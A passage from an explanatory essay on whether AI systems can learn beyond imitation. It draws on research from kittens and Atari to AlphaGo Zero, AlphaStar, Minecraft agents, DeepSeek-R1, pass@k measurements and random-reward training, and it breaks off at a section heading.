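The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision changes. Imagine an agent that has to decide whether to take an umbrella without seeing the weather. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day is as bad as getting wet without it, so the agent should take it when the chance of rain is above one half. We tell the agent that we will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at $q=0.375$, the ordinary chance of rain $p$ must satisfy

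$$0.375+0.625\,p=0.5$$

which gives $p=0.2$. Next we push the barometer needle down by hand, and the switching point stays the same. When we remove the clouds instead, it rises to 0.5. The agent's decisions thus reveal that rain depends on clouds and not on the barometer, even though nobody asked it about either.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Taking an umbrella meets this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
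- The best decision depends on the environment, so at least some shifts call for a different decision.
- The agent does well after every local intervention on every variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as moving an object a fixed distance.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions in which a variable can change without affecting expected utility.

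Richens and Everitt also let the agent know which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard.

The requirement to cope with every local intervention is very demanding, and an agent that copes with fewer may need only part of the causal model. The condition on the agent's decisions also excludes most of the tasks for which people use reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can work without this condition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that generalise across tasks. It also proves that an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action can act optimally without learning how its actions change the environment.

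The theorem applies however developers train the agent, so it doesn't settle how an agent must learn its causal model. Richens and Everitt warn that a reward signal may not be enough. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, rewarding success on those data won't show which is right. The proof also allows for learning by imitation. A complete record of a robust expert's decisions after every shift would contain the causal model, so an imitator could in principle extract it. Ordinary recordings are much less complete, so experiments are needed to show how much an agent can learn by watching.

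### Pairs in which only one learner has control

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and placed each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism moved the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked reached out a paw when approaching a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects. Those that had only ridden failed these tests.

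The passive kittens had the same kind of visual experience, but it didn't depend on their own movements. This suggests that animals need to act to connect sight with movement. The result is weak evidence about imitation, however, because the passive kittens weren't trying to copy anything, and they received no record of the muscle movements the active kittens had made.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested whether one neural network could learn to play Atari games from another's recorded play. The two networks had the same design, and each estimated how much reward every available action would bring. The active network played a game and learned from the results. The passive network trained on the same actions and rewards in the same order, but played only in tests. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed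 to learn to play well from data that were good enough for the active network.

The explanation is that the active network usually chose the action with the highest estimate, so the recordings contained few examples of the others. If the passive network overestimated one of those, nothing in its training corrected the mistake, and it chose that action when it played. When the active network made such a mistake, it tried the action, got a poor result and lowered its estimate.

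Ostrovski and colleagues then made the passive network's task easier by starting it as a copy of a trained network and continuing to train it on games that the original played. The copy started out as good as the original, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. When 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own games, much of the gap disappeared, and at 50% there was no gap.

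These results show how useful it is to test one's own mistakes, but the passive network was learning the value of actions from recorded rewards rather than imitating. When Ostrovski and colleagues instead trained it to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed. Those estimates included the actions the active network rejected, which a recording of its chosen moves would leave out. A passive learner can therefore do much better if it has access to a teacher's estimates for all the available actions.

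In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026), Schulz asked whether a language model learns something new faster after training in which its rewards depended on its answers. The design comes from a 1967 experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them. Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million parameters, and trained only some of their weights.

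Each copy played a two-turn game, choosing A or B on each turn. One copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. Both also received a small penalty for starting with B. After 64 training updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new game with different symbols.

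The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the test, their expected score rose by 4.02 percentage points more than their twins' did, with a 95% interval of 2.76 to 5.16. Both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates, so the advantage was in speed. The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting points, and 3.90 points with a model about three times the size.

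Schulz also tested copies that had skipped the reward training, to find out whether control over rewards had helped one twin or its absence had harmed the other. These copies learned about as fast as the twins whose rewards did not depend on their answers, and improved by 3.81 points less than the copies with control. Control had therefore helped, and training without it had done little harm.

But control had also changed what the copies practised. By the end of training, those with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their twins. Schulz trained further copies to imitate the first group's answers without seeing the rewards for each play. These imitators gained 3.35 points over the copies without reward training, or nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, although reward had been needed to produce the particular answers they imitated.

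A second experiment removed the difference in what the copies practiced. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed the answer "B, then A", and for the other Schulz assigned them at random. The new task had three possible answers at each of three steps, and this time both copies learned it from correct examples. The copy with consistent rewards learned faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 points (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45).

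The second experiment isn't evidence that a learner has to act for itself, because neither copy chose its own answers. The consistent rewards pushed the model towards one answer throughout, while the random ones kept changing the direction. Schulz leaves open whether any training with a consistent direction would have had the same effect. Good demonstrations also push in a consistent direction. The copies with consistent rewards also started the new task 2.92 points ahead, which may have affected how quickly they improved.

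The models were small, the games had only a handful of possible answers, and the copies already knew the rewarded answer before the experiment began. When the new game in the first experiment required the reverse answer, the advantage from the other starting points was 0.61 points, and the interval included zero. Schulz's results are a good reason to run the same test while training a large model, but they don't yet show that such a model would benefit.

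### Learning to experiment by watching

A learner might not need to act during training if watching could teach it how to investigate a new situation later. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* with a network trained only by behaviour cloning.

Each problem had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert changed each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best variable to change. The network trained on recordings of both stages. In every recording, D had no effect on E, directly or through other variables.

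Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network new problems in which D was the main influence on E. The network found this link through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the largest value of E. In a version with ten variables, the network received a list of the five that mattered. It experimented on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in the recordings.

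This is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument because Lampinen and colleagues' expert started each problem with no more information than the network had. The expert had to experiment, so the recordings showed how to go from not knowing to knowing. In the example of the boxes, the demonstrator already knew where the prize was, so no recording showed a search. Recordings of people who didn't know would have taught an imitator the correct odds. For an imitator that will have to find things out, a record of someone's search is therefore much more useful than a record of expert answers.

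Explanations can supply some of what the recordings leave out. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to pick out objects that differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture together, so the choices alone didn't show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when each property singled out a different object. In the same way, a note that the driver braked for a pedestrian would give a network the reason for braking, which it couldn't get from the brake light.

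They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. It had to experiment on objects to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could then solve problems involving the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

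Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that a system that only fits observed data cannot get beyond correlations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that experimental results still carry causal information when a model reads about them instead of running the experiment. Language models are trained on lab reports and similar texts, so this reply answers Pearl's argument as a general claim about such models.

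The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained solved small problems with a limited choice of experiments, and the recordings came from an expert who always experimented well. The networks also had to intervene during the test, since watching the variables wasn't enough. Lampinen and colleagues still expect systems that learn actively to develop more robust strategies, but they have shown that a system can learn how to experiment without doing any experiments during training.

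### Practising inside a learned world

Recordings can also provide an environment for an agent to practise in. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. The recordings, which OpenAI had collected for its own Minecraft agent, contain the screen images and the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

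Dreamer 4's training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next images from the previous images and the player's actions. Such a network is called a world model.
2. The system learned by behaviour cloning to choose actions for particular tasks, and learned to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The system practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which supplied the imagined results of its actions.

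Hafner and colleagues tested it in the real game, where it had an hour to find a diamond, starting with nothing. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions. The practice made the most difference to the hardest steps:

| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| World model, then behaviour cloning | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
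| World model, behaviour cloning, then practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The agent obtained a diamond in only seven of 1,000 attempts (0.7%), so the iron pickaxe gives a better measure of the gain. Much of that gain came before any practice, from learning to predict what would happen next. Reinforcement learning then added 12 percentage points without the agent playing the game or using new recordings.

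The world model needed few examples of actions to learn their effects. When Hafner and colleagues removed the mouse and keyboard data from all but 100 hours of video, the model kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game it had seen only in videos without action data. This is encouraging for robotics, because video is plentiful but records of the matching movements are scarce.

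A world model can suffer from causal confusion too. If it were given the player's goal of mining a diamond, it might predict a diamond whatever the player did, because the recordings selected for that task ended with one. Hafner and colleagues therefore kept information about the task out of its predictions. They also trained the predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra recordings of successful attempts, so that the model wouldn't predict success too often.

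The result was still an imperfect copy of the game. It could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A person completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it. A system that practises in such a copy can learn to exploit the copy's errors, and more practice there won't reveal them.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI systems that do research. A language model predicts the results of their experiments, which is much faster than running them. But the training then raises the predicted score, and an experiment predicted to succeed may actually fail, so someone still has to run at least some of the experiments to check the predictions.

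## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

Dreamer 4 got further in Minecraft by practising in a learned copy of the game than by copying recordings of people playing. There is a simple argument that copying alone has to stop at the level of the people who made the recordings. An imitator that reproduces a group's behaviour perfectly will match the group's average score, which can't be higher than the best member's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, lists as a common point of confusion how a system trained only to mimic an expert could do better than the expert.

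Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that the limit is real under certain conditions. Suppose $k$ people answer questions from the same pool, and each is equally likely to answer any question. Person $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. A network that minimises its loss perfectly learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$, so its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

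$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

If three people answer 40%, 50% and 60% of the questions correctly, their perfect imitator answers 50% correctly.

Most human writing does not meet the condition that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each scores 60%. If both answer everything equally often, a perfect imitator of their answers also scores 60%. But if each writes nine-tenths of the answers in their own field, the imitator scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=84\%$. People mostly write about things they know, so a perfect imitator of human text could already answer more questions correctly than any one writer.

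Even where the condition holds, an imitator can beat its best demonstrator without any reward, as long as it doesn't copy the demonstrators' behaviour exactly.

### Taking the most common choice

Suppose chess players find the best move in a position 60% of the time, and their mistakes are split evenly among four other moves. A perfect imitator also plays the best move 60% of the time. If it instead always chooses the move to which it assigns the highest probability, it plays the best move every time, because each mistake has only a 10% probability.

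Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes the learned probabilities $p(a)$ to

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 60% to 90%, and at 0.25 to 99.7%. Close to zero, the imitator almost always chooses the move that was most common among the people it copied.

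Choosing the majority's move does not correct mistakes that most players make. If 60% of players fall into a trap and 30% spot it, an imitator at low temperature falls into it every time, so it does worse in that position than the average player it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written game records. The records contained the moves and the result, but not the board positions or the players' ratings. They trained the first network only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The third network did not surpass its players.

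Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move. For the network trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one terrible move. Different players make different terrible moves, so a vote removes them. The network was still a modest player, choosing Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

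Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety, because in common positions the moves of players up to 1500 varied less than those of the weaker groups. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. If so, players rated 1500 are mostly held back by things none of them know, which a vote among them can't supply.

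The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three groups of players, and a small network that never sees the board may have had limits of its own. Some evidence for such limits comes from Maia, a family of chess programs that copy people at particular levels and do see the board. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every version plays above the level of the people it copies, and the strongest copies players rated about 1900. Lichess compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The project's website, Maia Chess, adds that Maia makes many of the same mistakes as people, as one would expect for mistakes that people share.

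Zhang and colleagues show that an imitator can remove errors, but they say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Combining people and copying the best

An imitator can also combine the skills of different people. Imagine ten specialists, each of whom knows a different one of ten subjects perfectly and guesses at random among 100 possible answers in the others. Each specialist answers 10.9% of all questions correctly. An imitator that copies all ten gives the right answer to any question a probability of 10.9% and each wrong answer 0.9%. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gets every question right.

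This works only if the non-specialists' guesses are spread across different answers. If the other nine share a misconception, they outvote the specialist. A language model is partly protected against this because the surrounding text often shows whether the writer is a specialist.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising, and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of linked facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources. For example, if one writer knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, someone who has read both can say where the company's founder was born, though neither writer could.

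A user can ask an imitator to act like its best demonstrators, for example by setting Maia to a high rating within its range of 600 to 2600, or by asking a language model to write like an expert. This selects from what the network has learned, but there would be no human games for training a setting far above the best human players.

Copying the best players does not guarantee playing as well as they do. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%, and then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting programs had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official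 ladder, better than 84% of players but more than 2,500 points below the winners they had copied last. Vinyals and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but compounding error is probably part of it, because a game involves thousands of actions.

Some methods add exploration to imitation. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that tries to resemble the expert and to visit situations it is uncertain about. It can exceed its demonstrations, but partly because the tasks reward seeking out new things, which would be a poor strategy for landing an aeroplane.

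### Go with and without human games

Go allows a better comparison of imitation and reward, because DeepMind measured the stages separately. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's first network on 160,000 games by strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. When it played without looking ahead, it had an Elo rating of 1,517. On the same scale, Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan, had 1,298, and Crazy Stone, a program ranked 6 dan, had 1,929. The network was therefore weaker than the people it imitated, probably because they had found their moves by looking ahead and it had to guess them without doing so.

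Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of this network with REINFORCE, using a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss against earlier versions of itself. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time, a gain of roughly one amateur rank on their scale. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, whereas an earlier imitation network built by some of the same researchers won 11%. AlphaGo's own imitation network already had a higher rating than Pachi, so that contrast overstates the effect of reward.

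A larger gain came from search, in which the program tries out promising moves and replies before choosing. Silver and colleagues tested a version that combined the imitation network with quick simulated games, whose moves came from another model trained on human play. It reached a rating of 2,416. No part of that version had learned from consequences, but the search used the exact rules of Go to play games to the end and count the score. Adding a value network, which had learned from 30 million self-play games to predict the winner, raised the rating to 2,890. With more computers, AlphaGo reached 3,140 and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil.

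The network trained by reward could beat the imitation network, but human games remained useful because the imitation network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training by reward favours the single best one.

In October 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned by repeating a cycle:

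1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by its network, which gives a probability $\pi(a)$ for each move $a$.
2. The rules determine the winner, $z$, which is 1 or −1.
3. Training changes the network so that its own move probabilities $p(a)$ come closer to those of the search, and its prediction of the winner, $v$, comes closer to $z$.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

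Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The second term is the loss for imitation, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero copies a version of itself that is stronger because it looks ahead, and each improvement in the copy improves the demonstrator. The ceiling argument still holds within each round, but the ceiling rises from one round to the next because the program learns from the search and the final score which moves work.

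Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to learn. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation network, no search | Human games | 1,517 |
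| The same network with search and simulated games | Human games | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | Human games, then self-play | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Self-play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | 5,185 |

The table exaggerates the effect of removing human games, because the later programs also had better networks. Changes to the network's design alone added over 1,000 points.

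AlphaGo Master learned from human games first and then used the same reinforcement learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play did not confine it to human strength. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on inputs that people had designed by hand, so that match doesn't show how much harm, if any, the human games did, though Sutton could cite it as a case where starting from human knowledge turned out worse.

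Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known before. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

### Where reward needed the human record

In StarCraft, by contrast, Vinyals and colleagues kept using human games after the imitation stage. They trained AlphaStar for 44 days in a league of programs that played one another, penalising it for straying from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarding it for following openings that people had used. Its ratings for the game's three factions rose to 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players.

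In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data helped, using a scale on which a program that never acts has a rating of 0. Reinforcement learning without human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitator raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the penalty for straying from the imitator raised it to 1,400, and adding the human openings raised it to 1,540. Reinforcement learning therefore helped far more when human data kept guiding the program's exploration.

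The reason is that good strategies are hard to find by chance. AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so training on reward leads it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can be good, it would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps by chance.

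OpenAI's Minecraft player is the clearest case of imitation and reward each depending on the other. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train it on online videos, but the videos don't show which keys people pressed. They paid people to play while a program recorded their keyboard and mouse input, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers actions from video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the network's input includes what happened afterwards. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a player on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

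Imitation alone produced a player that could chop down trees, swim, hunt and turn logs into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the people OpenAI had hired. Making a crafting table is an early step that takes a practised person about 50 seconds. The player improved a great deal after further imitation of people building simple houses, and began to make wooden and stone tools.

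**Training from scratch with rewards** achieved almost nothing. Baker and colleagues rewarded the network for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, one of the game's most advanced tools, but it never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. To get one log, a player must face a tree and hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. If a player presses the button at random half the time, the chance of holding it that long on any one attempt is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Training lasted for some 14 billion frames, so even a random player that always faced a tree would almost certainly never have got a log.

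With rewards added after imitation, the player surpassed people at making iron pickaxes and finding diamonds, but remained well behind them at making diamond pickaxes. The first attempt started from the general imitator. The player learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron, probably because the imitator almost never did so. Baker and colleagues then started again from an imitator with extra training on videos of the early game. After reinforcement learning, this player made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 57% for people with the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15% for people, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%.

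As with AlphaStar, the imitator had to keep influencing the training. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for drifting away from it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. While the player learned to collect logs and make planks, it apparently forgot later skills before it could earn any reward for them.

### How far the lesson of AlphaGo Zero carries

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that freedom from human knowledge had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become". The program's results support this claim for Go, setting aside the odd strategies that later beat strong self-taught programs. They support it less well for other activities, because Go gives a learner two things that most work doesn't.

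One is an exact score. A computer can always calculate who has won a game of Go, but this requires precise rules. The scoring rules that people use can be unclear if a game stops before the boundaries of territory are settled, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a version that a program can apply to any position. No such rule exists for deciding whether a history book is good or a company has treated its staff well. A developer can choose something measurable, such as sales, but a program that becomes superhuman at raising sales hasn't necessarily become better at things that sales don't measure.

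The other is an unlimited supply of quick attempts. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. It also had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could try a move during a search and then take it back. A company that tested 4.9 million pricing plans for a week each, one after another, would need about 94,000 years. It could test them in a simulation instead, but someone would have to build the simulation from what people already know about customers, or learn it from recordings.

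StarCraft and Minecraft also have exact scores and attempts that are easy to repeat, yet learning from reward from scratch failed in both. Go has two further advantages. Every game of self-play has a winner, even when both players move at random, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A random Minecraft player has no equally bad opponent to beat, and it collects no logs.

These failures show only what particular methods achieved with particular amounts of computation, and a better way of exploring might succeed without human data. But they count against Sutton's generalisation that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, because in both games starting from human play made reward useful.

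In mathematics and programming, as in Go, attempts are easy to make and can be checked automatically, but random attempts rarely succeed, as in Minecraft. One would therefore expect the most successful systems in these fields to start from human work and improve on it through reward, as AlphaProof did. It is less clear how much of a language model's ability after such training comes from the reward and how much it had already learned from people.

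## Whether reward creates new abilities or brings out old ones

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, so the model helps show how much a language model gains from reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

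They started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and used a short template to instruct it to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

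$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

This number replaces $(r-b)$ in REINFORCE. Ignoring the format reward, if four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. If only one is correct, it gets $+3.87$. As before, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal.

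Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often.

This training included no examples of such reasoning, but the model had already been trained on many. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reward to strengthen. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer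 93% of the time, whereas the untrained Minecraft player would almost never have collected a log.

### Counting attempts

A single attempt at a problem can miss a solution that a model finds only occasionally. Researchers look for these solutions with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

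Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@256 is $1-0.99^{256}\approx 92\%$. Training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%, while pass@256 falls to about 50%. With 69 or more attempts per problem, the base model does better than the trained one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. Its results on those problems changed as follows:

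| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On 821 similar problems held out of training, single-attempt success rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Other base models also overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts grew, and the same happened in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. Another trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four more.

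Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly selects from solutions the base model can already produce. They also measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and found that these solutions were among its more probable outputs.

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, after setting aside one ambiguous case, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for five of the six problems the base model had solved. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

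Imitation did better by this measure. A similar model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. In that case, imitation brought in solutions that reward had not, although DeepSeek-R1 had gained part of its own skill through reward. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same base model and mathematics data. On the Minerva problems, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

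Yue and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's knowledge lets it earn rewards in the first place, but also leads it to try mostly solutions like those it has read, so reward can seldom strengthen anything else. They expect that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment, could change this.

### Rewards that carry no information

If reward mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, even random rewards might improve its performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, two other model families, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

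Memorisation may explain part of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculation problems, which it couldn't have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and erratically with random ones, and its performance collapsed when the rewards were inverted.

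Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues offered a more general explanation in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). They trained two models with random rewards on different sets of questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 mathematics problems, but with 10,000 varied conversations it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3 lacks Qwen's strong leaning towards correct mathematical reasoning. After training on 100 mathematics questions, it fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics problems but kept most of its other abilities. Training on 10,000 mixed questions eventually damaged its abilities in every area they tested.

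Clay and colleagues argue that repeating a few questions many times makes a model more certain of the answers it was already likely to give. This helps if those answers are right and harms it if they are wrong. A wide range of questions instead makes its answers more random.

The experiments support this account of when random rewards help, but the mechanism is less clear. Clay and colleagues say that probable answers collect more rewards by chance because the model gives them more often. But when the method subtracts the group's average reward, probable answers also collect more penalties, and the two cancel out on average.

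Clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change between one batch of answers and the next, may break the tie. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule stops rewarding further increases. A token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, and other researchers calculate that its bias is too small to teach the model anything. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

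The effect may not be limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction made a large difference to later accuracy in an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model. Evidently the instruction can prompt useful behaviour even when there is no problem to solve, and random updates sometimes strengthen that behaviour.

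A higher score after reward training is thus weak evidence that a model learned from being right or wrong. Researchers also need to know how much the same model would have improved with random rewards, preferably tested on problems newer than its pretraining data.

### Problems the base model did not solve

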